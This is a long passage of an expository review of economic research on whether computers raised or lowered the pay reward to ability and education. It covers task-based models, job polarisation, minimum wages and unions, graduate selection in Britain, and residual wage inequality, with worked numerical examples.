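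This procedure could create a false decline in the reward to ability. The estimated age profiles differ by sex and education but not by ability, so the method assumes that abler people have the same advantage at 25 as at 60. Suppose instead that in every generation the ablest graduates earn 10% more than the least able at 30 and 40% more at 60, perhaps because employers take years to find out who is good at the job. The data would then show an advantage of about 40% for the oldest generation and much closer to 10% for the youngest, even though the reward at each age had not changed.

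Another difficulty is that by 2009 all three generations were working in an economy full of computers. If design software narrowed the gap between abler and less able architects, it should have done so for architects of 60 as well as those of 35. Comparing generations in the same decade can show the effects of 1970s technology only if conditions early in people's careers affected their pay for life.

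Ichino and colleagues cite evidence that the time at which people enter the labour market has long-lasting effects on their pay and employment, so they treat each generation as a separate labour market in which a graduate born in 1954 does not compete with one born in 1956. They also note that other researchers use equivalent procedures, and that the flat premium they find agrees with the hourly wages that Blundell and colleagues took from surveys in successive years. That agreement is reassuring about the gap between graduates and non-graduates, but it cannot be used to check the gap between abler and less able workers because the survey that Blundell and colleagues used has no ability test.

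### Relative pay or relative numbers?

The ability ratio can fall because of changes in relative pay or in relative numbers, and the published figures allow an estimate of how much of the fall came from numbers. There were about 6.6 graduates from the highest third for each one from the lowest in the oldest generation, and about 4.1 in the youngest. Raising these figures to the power of 0.416, as the formula requires, gives 2.19 and 1.81. If relative pay had not changed, the ability ratio among graduates would still have fallen from 3.28 to about 2.71, which is roughly seven tenths of the estimated fall.

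Most of the levelling among graduates therefore reflects a growing number of less able graduates whose relative pay did not fall. In the model, this is evidence that employers wanted more of them. The strength of this evidence depends on the elasticity of 2.4, which Card and Lemieux estimated for the substitution of graduates for non-graduates. Ichino and colleagues also use it for the substitution of abler graduates for less able ones. Their data cannot identify the elasticity separately from the productivity ratios, so they had to take it from elsewhere.

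Employers may find it much easier to replace one graduate with another than to replace a graduate with a non-graduate. In the extreme case, an abler graduate does the work of, say, one and a half less able ones, and their relative numbers do not affect their relative pay. The estimate of technological change would then depend only on the change in relative pay. Graduates' lifetime earnings did converge, so the estimate would still show technology favouring less able graduates, but by less.

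The evidence of levelling is weaker for non-graduates than for graduates, because lifetime earnings rose in both the highest and the lowest third. The most able became scarcer among non-graduates as more of them took degrees, and the least able became more common as fewer people left school without qualifications. These changes in numbers may account for most of the fall from 1.36 to 1.02.

The estimated education bias among the most able workers also depends on the elasticity. The graduate premium fell in that group, so the finding that technology favoured graduates comes only from the model's large adjustment for their growing number. Ichino and colleagues have published their programs, so other economists could check how much each result changes with a different elasticity.

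### Ability scores from later life

People in the sample took the tests between the ages of 24 and 72, so a degree might itself have raised their scores, in which case the scores would partly measure education. Ichino and colleagues address this with the 1970 British Cohort Study, which tested the same people at ages 5, 10 and 34. The gap in scores between those who later graduated and those who had only the school qualifications grew until age 10 but not between 10 and 34, although the graduates had been to university in the meantime.

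This is good evidence that university did not raise the scores much, at least up to the age of 34. It does not show what happened over the next three decades. Clouston and colleagues found in 2012 that people with more higher education had better scores in midlife than others with the same scores in adolescence. Ichino and colleagues reply that this correlation need not mean that education caused the difference.

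Work could also affect the scores. If well-paid, demanding jobs keep people mentally sharp, some of the oldest generation will have high scores because of their careers. The link between ability and pay would then look too strong in that generation, and the fall in later generations would be overstated. But a test at 65 may also measure someone's ability at 20 less accurately than a test at 30 does. That would put more of the oldest people in the wrong ability group, making the pay gap in their generation look too small and hiding part of the fall. Comparing people only with others born in the same year removes the average effect of ageing but doesn't correct either of these errors.

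The scores might also reflect personality or family background rather than ability. Ichino and colleagues repeated the analysis with measures of five broad personality traits, and again with a model in which family background affects pay directly as well as through education. Their conclusions hardly changed, although the second version used coarser groups and gave less precise estimates.

### Where computers enter the argument

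The study infers the effect of computers from differences between generations, without any measure of computer use. The timing of those differences is only partly what one would expect if computers caused them. Among graduates, about nine tenths of the fall in the ability ratio came between the first two generations. The ratio then hardly moved, even though people born after 1970 spent more of their careers with computers and the internet. Among non-graduates, about four fifths of the fall came between the last two generations.

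Graduates may have got computers first. American graduates were still twice as likely as high school graduates to use a computer at work in 2003. If Britain was similar, the gap between abler and less able workers should have narrowed later among non-graduates. This explanation is plausible, but it was chosen to fit the result.

Ichino and colleagues look for more direct evidence in people's occupations. They expect computers to have helped less able workers most in cognitive jobs and in non-routine jobs. In both, the weight of the ablest relative to the least able fell and the weight of graduates relative to non-graduates rose, as their account predicts. But their graphs compare these jobs only with all jobs combined. A sharper test would check whether the ability ratio fell less in jobs where computers were of little use.

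The occupations date from 2011–2013. The data list no occupation for 5,011 people, most of whom had probably retired, and about 3,000 of these people belong to the oldest generation. The figures for that generation therefore come from little more than a third of its members, all still working in their late fifties or older. Anyone who had changed jobs because of computers appears only in the new job. Ichino and colleagues call this evidence "only suggestive".

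Bigoni and colleagues, who include all three of the original researchers, acknowledge that it is hard to isolate the effect of computers by comparing generations, and that answering the question requires data from more than one country.

The model is also limited because it does not divide the two architects' work into tasks, but only assigns each of them a productivity weight. It therefore cannot distinguish software that took over the drafting from software that made both architects better at design, though the two could have very different effects on who gains.

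## The view that the effect depends on which tasks the computer takes over

In the best-known account, the industries that computerised fastest also shifted fastest towards graduates, but nobody had explained what computers did that made graduates more useful. Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who wrote the 1996 paper behind Ichino and colleagues' mechanism, addressed this question with David Autor in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). The paper divides jobs into tasks and argues that computers replace people in some tasks and make them more productive in others, so the effect on someone's pay depends on which tasks that person does.

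### What a program can do

Routine tasks are those that a programmer can reduce to explicit rules. They may be cognitive, such as bookkeeping, or manual, such as moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. Reading a scrawled cheque and driving through city traffic counted as non-routine in 2003 because most adults could do them but nobody could write out the rules. Software that learns from examples can now do both, but it played little part in the computerisation of the decades before 2003. The non-routine tasks that mattered most to the argument were solving problems, persuading people and managing them.

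The model has one equation for output:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β.

R is routine work done by people, C is the same work done by computers, N is non-routine work, and β, between zero and one, is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. R and C are added together because either can replace the other.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the price of computing falls by 10%. Pay for a unit of routine work also falls by 10%, since no firm will pay a person more than a computer costs for the same work. Firms then use about 23% more routine work for each unit of non-routine work. This makes non-routine work more productive, so its pay rises by about 11%. For example, a lawyer can search more past cases, and a manager gets sales figures sooner. Some people switch to non-routine work because they can now earn more doing it. The economy uses more routine work than before, but people do less of it and computers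 do the rest.

The people who switch to non-routine work are those who are best at it relative to routine work. In their model, Autor and colleagues assume that these are mostly more educated people, which is how they explain the growing demand for graduates.

### How American jobs changed

Autor and colleagues measured tasks using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government reference book for which officials had observed workplaces and scored more than 12,000 occupations. They converted the scores to percentiles of the 1960 workforce, so the average for every kind of task was 50 in that year. Between 1970 and 1998, the average rose by 6.8 points for analytic tasks and 11.5 points for interactive tasks such as managing people. It fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 points for routine manual ones. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s.

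Industries that relied heavily on routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers, as the model predicts. If an industry's routine share was 10 percentage points higher than another's in 1960, its share of workers using computers was about 13 percentage points higher by 1997. The industries that computerised fastest also moved fastest from routine to non-routine tasks in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but not in the 1960s. This timing is reassuring because the link between computers and graduates' share of the wage bill did appear in data from the 1960s. But the result depends somewhat on how one measures tasks. With a broader measure of interactive work, the industries that later computerised fastest were already shifting towards such work in the 1960s.

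Tasks also changed among people with the same education. From 1980 to 1998, interactive work within industries grew by 4.4 points a decade, and computerisation could account for 3.1 of those points. More than three quarters of those 3.1 points came from changes in the jobs held by people at a given level of education, rather than from industries hiring more educated people. The pattern was clearest among high school graduates and people with some college. The estimates for college graduates were in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

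Some jobs kept the same title while their tasks changed. In 1976, the Department of Labor's careers handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000, many secretaries were also training new staff and doing research on the internet.

Autor and colleagues estimate that computer-related task changes explain 20% to 25% of the growth in demand for college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998 when they count only movement between occupations. When they add changes within occupations, the share is 60% to 90% of the growth after 1980. This higher range is less reliable because it uses the within-occupation changes predicted from computerisation, whereas the changes that officials recorded added nothing to demand for graduates, because some offset others. The calculation also assumes that computerisation caused the task changes, which Autor and colleagues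 call an illustration.

### Fewer jobs in the middle

Many routine jobs paid middling wages. Cleaners and care workers earned less, but their work required eyesight, dexterity and common sense that programmers could not reproduce. So if computers take over routine work, employment should shrink in the middle of the pay scale and grow at both ends. Economists call this job polarisation.

Acemoglu and Autor (2011) formalized this view in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*. In their model, workers with low, middle and high skill each do the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage. When machines take over the middle tasks, middle-skill workers have to compete for easier or harder work, and their pay falls relative to both other groups. The model can also explain why some workers' real pay fell, because workers can lose outright when a machine takes over the tasks they do best. Katz and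 Murphy's equation doesn't explain this, since it assumes that the two kinds of labour work together, so technology that makes graduates more productive also raises non-graduates' pay.

Data in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) show that American employment has polarised since 1980. The table covers the occupations that best illustrate the pattern. The 2018 shares come from adding up the published changes per decade, and pay is in constant dollars.

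| Occupations | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Share of employment, 1980 | Share of employment, 2018 | Growth in real pay per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and executives | $22 | 12.6% | 16.6% | 9% |
| Professionals, including financial sales | $20 | 16.0% | 22.3% | 7% |
| Production workers and operatives | $16 | 16.6% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Clerical and administrative staff | $14 | 16.2% | 12.5% | 4% |
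| Personal, health, cleaning and protective services | $9–$11 | 9.4% | 13.8% | 3–5% |

Production workers fit the model well, since their share of employment roughly halved and their real pay stagnated. Clerical staff fit it less well, because their share also fell but their pay grew about as fast as that of service workers.

### Whose tasks did machines take?

In *A task-based approach to inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo define automation as technology that expands the set of tasks capital can perform. In another paper that year, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, they estimated how much automation had contributed to changes in American pay. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated what share of each group's tasks machines had taken over, based on how much routine work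 the group did and how far labour's share of income had fallen in the industries that employed it.

The groups that lost the most tasks had the slowest wage growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that these groups' relative wage declines accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades. Their model also explains how automation can greatly increase inequality while adding little to productivity. A firm saves little when it replaces a worker with a machine that costs only slightly less, even though the worker may lose a great deal.

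The estimate is less informative about computers, because automation also includes industrial robots and other specialised machinery. It is even less informative about ability, because the method groups people partly by education and assigns the same loss of tasks to everyone in a group. The result therefore concerns pay differences between groups rather than between more and less able people who are otherwise alike.

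### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Employment in clerical and other routine occupations fell in many rich countries, but pay in those occupations did not consistently fall. Autor and Thompson explain this by distinguishing how many tasks a machine takes over from how much expertise those tasks require. They define expertise as the ability to perform particular tasks and assume that people who can do a hard task can also do every easier one.

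Expertise raises pay partly by limiting who can do a job. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both work to prevent collisions, but few people can do a controller's job. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) reports median annual earnings of $137,380 for controllers and $36,370 for crossing guards.

The second important assumption is that employers cannot easily split up a job, so a worker must be able to do every task that a machine does not do. For example, an invented laboratory job has two tasks, labelling samples and interpreting results, and each takes half the day. Anyone can label samples, but only 20 people in town can interpret results, so only those 20 can do the job. People without this skill can earn $120 a day elsewhere. If a machine that costs $2 a sample takes over one of the tasks, each worker can process twice as many samples.

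| | Samples per worker per day | Price per sample | Daily pay | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 10 | $20 | $200 | 20 |
| Machine labels samples | 20 | $14 | $240 | 20 |
| Machine interprets results | 20 | $8 | $120 | 60 |

If the machine does the labelling, the same 20 experts process 400 samples a day. The price must fall to $14 to attract enough customers, but each worker still earns 20 × ($14 − $2) = $240. If the machine interprets the results instead, anyone can do the remaining work. New workers enter until the job pays no more than other jobs, and the lower price raises demand to 1,200 samples a day. The original experts lose 40% of their pay, and three times as many people do the job.

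The example assumes that customers buy many more samples when the price falls. If they wanted only 200 samples a day at any price, either machine would halve the number of workers needed. Autor and Thompson's model also assumes that demand for each occupation's output responds strongly to price.

### What happened in 303 occupations

Two real occupations closely resemble the laboratory example. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them with problems that required specialised knowledge. Between 1980 and 2018, average hourly pay for bookkeepers and accounting clerks rose from about $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Computers took over the harder parts of stock and inventory clerks' work, such as computing prices, and left the clerks with counting and stocking. Their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.43,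 and their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the words in the descriptions, on the theory that specialists use words that are rare elsewhere and tend to appear in only one field. "Luminance", for example, is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color". The measure works reasonably well overall, since occupations with higher scores pay more, but it fails for managers, whose official tasks include phrases such as "improve efficiency" that contain no specialised words.

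When changes in an occupation's tasks raised its expertise by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay grew by about 1.8% more and its employment by about 5% less. These estimates hold constant the change in the number of tasks. Occupations that gained tasks tended to grow in both pay and employment.

The changes in expertise might have had causes other than automation, so Autor and Thompson also predicted them from each occupation's routine tasks in 1977. About two thirds of the tasks that later disappeared were routine, compared with a sixth of the new ones. Relative pay fell in occupations where routine tasks had been the harder part of the job and rose where they had been the easier part. This is the best evidence for the theory, because the prediction uses only information from before most of the changes happened.

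The corresponding result for employment is weaker and appears only after leaving out four occupations in which employment collapsed, including telephone operators. The model rests on the assumption that every job contains something machines cannot do, so it explains little about cases where they take over nearly all of a job. Even for pay, changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the variation between occupations that remains after controlling for broad type of work and number of tasks.

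When a job becomes easier, average pay can fall because employers pay existing workers less or because less skilled people enter the job (a composition effect). The study's estimates suggest that both happened but are too imprecise to show how much each contributed. Inventory clerks' average pay could therefore have fallen by 13% even if most of those who stayed in the job lost much less.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, find that new kinds of work create new forms of expertise for which employers pay a premium. Workers whose old skills have lost their value may still be worse off, because the premium goes to those who learn the new ones.

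### Who asks whom for help

Computers also changed how people work together. In *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (2006), Luis Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg modelled firms in which workers solve the problems they can and pass harder ones to a manager. In their model, easier communication and easier access to knowledge have opposite effects on pay gaps among workers.

Suppose two technicians each face 100 problems, worth $1 each. The abler one can solve 80 and the other 60, and a manager solves the rest for 50 cents each. The technicians then earn $90 and $80, so the abler one earns 12.5% more. If e-mail reduces the manager's charge to 25 cents, they earn $95 and $90, and the gap falls to about 6%, because solving a problem without help now saves less money. But e-mail also lets managers help more people. A manager who can solve more problems than a rival applies that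 advantage to a larger team, so pay gaps widen among managers and between managers and workers.

Better access to knowledge instead lets technicians look up or learn the answers themselves. In the model, abler people find this easier. Suppose learning a procedure takes the abler technician six hours and the other eight, and a searchable manual saves each of them four hours. They now need two and four hours, so the abler technician, who used to learn a third faster, learns twice as fast, and the gap in what they know widens. This depends on the manual saving both the same number of hours. If it halved both times, the abler technician would still learn only a third faster.

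ICT includes both databases and e-mail systems, and many firms bought them together. The model therefore makes no single prediction about ability unless we know which costs fell more. It ranks people by cognitive ability rather than by education, so its predictions can apply to people with the same degree.

Timothy Bresnahan argued that computers complement cognitive and social skills, and that their main effect was on organisations. In *Computerisation and Wage Dislocation* (1999), he doubted that personal computers on skilled workers' desks explained much of the rise in demand for skill. He attributed more of it to large systems that changed how whole departments worked. A bank, for example, might once have employed rooms of clerks to collect loan applications and check them against its rules. A central system can do both, leaving a smaller staff to design the rules, handle unusual cases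 and talk to customers.

If Bresnahan is right, comparing computer users with non-users is a poor way to measure the effects of computers. A clerk can lose a job to a system without ever using it, and a manager can benefit from the same system by reading its reports on paper. The effects may also come years after the purchase, because redesigning a department takes longer than installing a machine. Autor and colleagues left such reorganisation out of their model but thought it reinforced the shift towards non-routine work.

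### Why the reward to ability could rise or fall

Under the task view, computers can raise or lower the reward to ability among people with the same education. The reward falls if computers take over the tasks in which abler people had the largest advantage, and rises if computers take over the tasks that everyone did about equally well.

Suppose two insurance assessors have the same degree, and for each claim they calculate the loss and then negotiate a settlement. If both negotiate in two hours, but the abler one calculates the loss in one hour and the other in three, a claim takes them three and five hours, so the abler one settles 67% more claims. Software that does the calculation removes this gap. If instead both calculate the loss in two hours, but the abler one negotiates in one hour and the other in two, the abler one settles 33% more claims without the software. With it, the advantage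 grows to 100%, because the assessors now spend all their time on the task in which they differ.

Abler non-graduates may also find it easier to move from clerical work to supervising or selling, and so escape the fall in pay for routine work that their less able colleagues face. This would widen pay gaps among non-graduates even if software narrowed them within each clerical job. The ability that matters may also change, since negotiating and supervising depend partly on social skills that tests of cognitive ability do not measure.

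None of the main studies in this tradition measures individual ability. The closest evidence comes from Autor and Thompson's expertise score, which predicts pay even among occupations whose workers have similar levels of education. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 14 log points more in 1980 and 17 in 2018. This suggests that the reward for specialised knowledge rose slightly, but these figures compare the average pay of occupations, and a person can have rare expertise without unusual cognitive ability.

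The view allows the overall reward to ability to rise or fall, so neither result can refute it. Economists can test it by specifying in advance which tasks computers took over and which of those tasks abler people did better. For example, if computers mainly replaced quick and accurate clerical work among non-graduates but left graduates with harder problems, the reward to ability should have fallen among non-graduates and risen among graduates. Ichino and colleagues instead estimate that abler people's productivity advantage shrank in both groups, and in non-routine jobs too.

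## The view that institutions, supply and selection explain most of the change

Card and DiNardo based their 2002 critique on timing. They reckoned that most of the growth in American wage inequality had happened by the late 1980s, but only about a quarter of workers used a computer on the job in 1984. In the 1990s, offices went online and computers became far more powerful, but overall inequality hardly grew. Sceptics like them accept that computers changed work, but think that a lower minimum wage, weaker unions, the supply of graduates and changes in who goes to college explain more of the change in pay.

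### When pay gaps grew, and for whom

Katz and Murphy's equation can fit almost any history of pay if its users can choose when growth in demand speeds up or slows down. Card and DiNardo therefore asked what the computer explanation predicts about the timing of pay changes and about particular groups of workers.

David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney replied in 2008 that the apparent stability of pay inequality in the 1990s hid two different trends. The gap between high earners and the middle widened steadily from 1980 into the 2000s, while the gap between the middle and low earners widened in the 1980s and then stopped growing. Job polarisation could produce this pattern. They restored a role for technology in the upper half of the distribution but gave up the idea that computers steadily raised the reward to skill at every level.

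The simple theory that computers widened pay gaps by raising demand for skill does not easily explain the pay gap between men and women. American women working full time earned about 62% as much as men in 1979 and 77% in 1993. If employers were paying more for unobserved skill, and women earned less partly because they had less work experience, the gap should have widened. It may have narrowed because women were more likely than men to use a computer at work, but in that case it should have kept narrowing through the 1990s, and it barely changed. The pay gap between black and white men also changed little, although black workers used computers less.

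Defenders of the technology explanation can answer that women were gaining experience and entering better-paid occupations in the 1980s, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of technology. That is fair, but anyone who makes this argument also accepts that relative pay can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with computers.

Defenders of the skill-biased view have a better answer on age. Card and Lemieux found in 2001 that the college premium had doubled among younger American men over 30 years but stayed nearly constant among older men. If computers make graduates more productive, they should do so at 55 as well as at 30. Card and Lemieux attributed the difference to supply, because growth in the share of graduates slowed among people born after about 1950 and employers cannot easily replace a young graduate with an old one. They estimated an elasticity of substitution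 between age groups of 4 to 6. At an elasticity of 5, a 10% fall in the relative number of young graduates raises the premium among the young by about 2% compared with the premium among the old. The age pattern is therefore compatible with steadily growing demand for graduates, after accounting for each generation's supply.

### The minimum wage and unions

The federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose by nearly half, so it lost about a third of its purchasing power. A lower minimum lets the lowest wages fall further behind the middle without any change in technology. In 1996 John DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux estimated what the distribution of pay in 1988 would have looked like if the minimum wage had kept its 1979 purchasing power. They attributed about a quarter of the growth in the gap between high-paid and low-paid men to the lower minimum,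 and a larger share of the growth in the gap among women. In 1999 David Lee compared places where the same federal minimum was high or low relative to local pay, and concluded that the fall in the minimum could account for much of the growth in inequality in the lower half of the distribution.

Later work lowered these estimates. Lee measured both the minimum wage and low pay relative to the local median, so any error in the median moved both figures together and exaggerated the link between them. Autor, Manning and Smith (2016), in *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to US Wage Inequality*, corrected for this and added two decades of data, in which many states had set their own minimums. They concluded that the minimum wage did not cause most of the growth in lower-half inequality after 1980. In the working-paper version, they found effects typically less than half as large as earlier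 estimates, and almost negligible among men.

The minimum wage therefore explains part of what happened to low-paid women's pay, but it cannot explain why high earners' pay rose relative to the middle, because hardly anyone in the upper half earns close to the minimum.

Unions affected workers higher up the pay scale, especially men. Between 1973 and 2007, union membership in the American private sector fell from 34% to 8% among men and from 16% to 6% among women. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld estimated in 2011 that this decline explains a fifth to a third of the growth in hourly wage inequality, about as much as growing pay gaps by education do. Their estimate includes the effect on non-union firms, some of which raise pay to keep unions out. That effect is hard to measure because places with strong unions differ from other places in many ways.

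Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Giovanni Violante argued in 2001 that skill-biased change itself weakened unions, because skilled workers could earn more outside union pay scales and had less reason to stay in unions. If so, technology caused some of the widening in pay gaps attributed to weaker unions. But private-sector union membership had been falling since the 1950s, so computers can have caused only part of the decline, and the case for union decline as a separate cause largely stands.

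### A boom in demand that ended around 2000

The American college premium stopped climbing, and neither the minimum wage nor unions explain why. *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand, 2016) attributes the change to a stall in managerial, professional and technical employment, which had grown strongly until about 2000, while the number of graduates kept growing. Graduates increasingly took clerical, sales and service jobs, and pushed less educated workers into worse jobs or out of work.

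In their model, cognitive workers build things that last, such as computer systems and the procedures that go with them. Suppose an economy needs 100 systems, and each takes one specialist a year to build and a tenth of a specialist's time each year to maintain. If firms build 20 a year, they need 20 specialists in the first year and 28 in the fifth, when they also have 80 systems to maintain. In the sixth year the technology is at its widest use, with all 100 systems running, but firms need only 10 specialists to maintain them.

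In this account, computers still have a large effect on demand, but only while firms are installing them. The account can also explain why the premium levelled off instead of collapsing, because graduates who take less skilled jobs compete with non-graduates and so hold down non-graduates' pay too.

O'Mahony and colleagues instead attribute the falling graduate premium mainly to the growing supply of graduates. In their eight countries, ICT was associated with a higher premium throughout 1995–2019, and in the industries that produce most AI patents, the link between technology and the premium grew stronger after 2005. This evidence does not rule out a slowdown in demand, because computers can keep complementing graduates while firms' spending on computers grows more slowly. The stall in cognitive employment is well documented, but its cause is less certain, since two recessions and a surge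 of Chinese imports also hit the American labour market in the decade after 2000.

### How selection can move the college premium

Britain's graduate pay premium stayed flat while the share of graduates tripled, which is puzzling. One possible explanation is a composition effect, in which the mix of people who graduate changed.

In a simple example, five people score 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on an ability test. Without a degree, each earns ten cents an hour per point, and a degree raises pay by 20%. At first only the person who scored 120 graduates. Then college expands by one place.

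| Who graduates | Average ability of graduates | Average ability of non-graduates | Measured premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 only | 120 | 95 | 52% |
| 120 and 110 | 115 | 90 | 53% |
| 120 and 90 | 105 | 97 | 30% |

A degree adds 20% to pay in every row. If the new place goes to the next ablest person, average ability falls by five points among both graduates and non-graduates, and the premium hardly changes. If it goes to the person who scores 90, perhaps because their parents can pay, average ability falls among graduates and rises among non-graduates, and the premium drops by 22 percentage points.

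Selection could therefore have kept the British premium flat in two ways. Technology may have raised the price of graduates' work while colleges admitted weaker students, or the price may have fallen while the ability gap between graduates and non-graduates grew.

Blundell and colleagues tested how large a fall in the graduate pay premium selection could have hidden. Graduates made up 16% of people born in 1965–1969 and 34% of those born in 1975–1979, so just over half of the younger graduates were "joiners" who would not have gone to university ten years earlier. Nobody can identify the joiners, so Blundell and colleagues compared two extreme assumptions: that the joiners are the lowest-paid graduates, and leaving them out shows how pay changed for the rest, or that they are as able as other graduates and no correction is needed. A matching calculation for non-graduates allows for the loss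 of their best-paid members to university. Between these two generations, the corrected premium fell by at most about 5%. For people born in 1985–1989 the possible fall is about 15%, so selection may have hidden more in later years.

These limits depend on the assumption that a single kind of ability determines both who graduates and who earns more, so that joiners are never more able than the graduates they join. Ichino and colleagues show that family background also mattered in Britain, and the survey used for the calculation has no ability test.

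The same limitation applies to *The college wage premium and the expansion of higher education* (Walker and Zhu, 2008), which found no significant fall in the premium for young British graduates during the expansion, except among men in the bottom quarter of unobserved skill. Blundell and colleagues found that the premium fell at the bottom because low-paid non-graduates' wages rose, while the gap between middling and low-paid graduates stayed the same. This suggests that the exception does not reflect weaker graduates. The national minimum wage, which Britain introduced in 1999, may partly explain why low-paid non-graduates' wages rose.

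### Firms that reorganised when graduates arrived

Blundell and colleagues think that the increase in graduates itself raised demand for them. Managers in a centralised firm make the decisions and coordinate everyone else, while workers in a decentralised firm share information through computers and make more decisions themselves, which suits graduates better. American firms developed this way of working first because they had more graduates. British firms could copy it, but doing so was not profitable for most of them until they could hire enough graduates.

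Suppose a centralised team of two graduates and six non-graduates and a decentralised team of four graduates and three non-graduates each produce $90 of output an hour. If competition removes all profit, both kinds of team can survive only if graduates earn $15 an hour and non-graduates $10. A town with 240 graduates and 540 non-graduates can employ everyone in 80 centralised and 20 decentralised teams. If 180 of the non-graduates had taken degrees, 10 centralised and 100 decentralised teams would employ everyone at the same wages.

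If graduates' pay fell to $14, a decentralised team would cost $86 and a centralised one $88. Firms would form more decentralised teams and bid graduates' pay back up. The premium starts to fall only once firms have converted all their centralised teams.

The standard theory can also produce a flat premium, but only if demand for graduates happened to speed up and slow down in step with supply for two decades, which Blundell and colleagues consider improbable. They also compared 19 UK regions between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s. Among people aged 30 to 34, the number of graduates per non-graduate roughly tripled in Northern Ireland and more than quadrupled in London, but the pay gap changed little in most regions, however much supply had grown. In their preferred estimate, a 10% rise in relative supply lowers the premium by at most 0.5%, compared with 7% in Katz and Murphy's American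 data.

The regional comparison would miss a fall in the premium that spread across the whole country. Extra graduates in Leeds might cause such a fall, because graduates can move and firms in different regions sell to the same customers.

Blundell and colleagues designed the model to produce a flat premium, so matching that premium does not show that the model is right, as they acknowledge. They therefore tested it on who becomes a manager. Among people aged 30 to 34, the share of managers with a degree rose from about 25% in the early 1990s to over 50% after 2010, while the share of graduates who were managers fell from 23% to 19%. The model predicts both changes. If technology had mainly made graduates better managers, the share of graduates who were managers should have risen. However, some fall is likely whenever the number of graduates grows faster than the number of management jobs.

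More direct evidence comes from a survey that asked British employees in 1998, 2004 and 2011 how much influence they had over their tasks, pace and methods. Employees' influence was about 0.1 standard deviations higher where the local share of graduates was 10 percentage points higher, and the link was stronger for non-graduates. Decentralised firms might have been attracting graduates, so Blundell and colleagues predicted each area's share of graduates from how many residents were born in the 1970s and how educated the parents' generation was, and found about the same result. This is good evidence that graduates encouraged firms to reorganise. But influence rose by about 0.6 standard deviations between 1998 and 2011, and by this estimate even the full rise in graduates from 11% to 33% would raise it by only about 0.2, so most of the reorganisation must have had other causes.

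Blundell and colleagues argue that the same technology can widen the pay gap in the country that invents it and leave the gap unchanged in a country that adopts it later. They therefore reject the argument, often made by sceptics, that if technology drove pay, premiums should have moved alike in countries with access to the same computers. They looked at 11 countries, including Britain, that started with a smaller share of graduates than the United States and then increased it quickly. The pay ratio showed no clear trend in seven, rose in South Korea and Spain, and fell in Norway and Sweden. O'Mahony and colleagues, however, find no major difference between countries that lead in technology and those that follow. In their data, extra graduates do lower the premium, and investment in organisation affects it less than investment in ICT or research.

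Ichino and colleagues find that technology favoured graduates among the ablest third of Britons, but this result depends on a large adjustment for the supply of graduates. The result does not hold if extra graduates hardly lower the graduate pay premium, as the regional comparison suggests.

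## Does a wider spread of pay among equally educated workers mean that skill pays more?

American men at the 90th percentile of weekly pay for their schooling and experience earned about 2.5 times as much as those at the 10th percentile in 1970, and about 3.3 times as much in 1988. Juhn, Murphy and Pierce concluded in *Wage Inequality and the Rise in Returns to Skill* (1993) that employers had come to pay more for unobserved skill. If they were right, the reward to ability probably rose as computers spread. The best-known account of computers and pay relies on their conclusion for most of its early evidence about ability.

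### What the conclusion takes for granted

Growth in the variance of residual pay means a higher return to skill only if neither the spread of workers' skills nor the noise grew. Juhn and colleagues said they chose to interpret the trend as a rising price of skill because this seemed the most complete and compact description of the facts.

They used the March Current Population Survey, a yearly government household survey, and studied men who worked full time. Between 1964 and 1988, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of these men's pay grew by 37 log points. Higher returns to education and experience accounted for 13 of those points, and wider pay gaps among men with the same education and experience accounted for 21. Their table labels the 21 points "unobserved prices and quantities" because the calculation cannot separate the two.

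Juhn and colleagues considered whether recent generations had more varied skills, perhaps because schools had become more unequal. In that case, pay gaps should have grown from one generation to the next but not within a generation as it aged. They found that gaps grew both between and within generations. Among men who started work between 1959 and 1964, the pay gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from 113 log points in 1964 to 140 in 1988. Among men with up to six years of experience, it rose from 113 to 138 over the same years.

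This makes it unlikely that the young alone were responsible. But Lochner and colleagues point out that the comparison shows only that different generations had about equally varied skills in any given year, not whether skills became more varied in all of them at once. They also note that, from 1970 to 1988, residual gaps grew 20% to 30% more within generations than at fixed levels of experience, as we would expect if people's skills increasingly diverged during their careers.

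### An older and better educated workforce

Lemieux (2005), in *Increasing Residual Wage Inequality*, argued that much of the growth in residual inequality was a composition effect, because the workforce had shifted toward more experienced and educated workers, whose pay varies more. The variance of log pay residuals was about 0.10 among men who had not finished high school and had at most ten years of experience, and about 0.40 among men with postgraduate education and more than 30 years of experience.

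Suppose these were the only two groups, and the less educated one made up 80% of workers. The average variance would be 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16. If the less educated group's share fell to 60%, the average would rise to 0.22, even though pay had not changed within either group.

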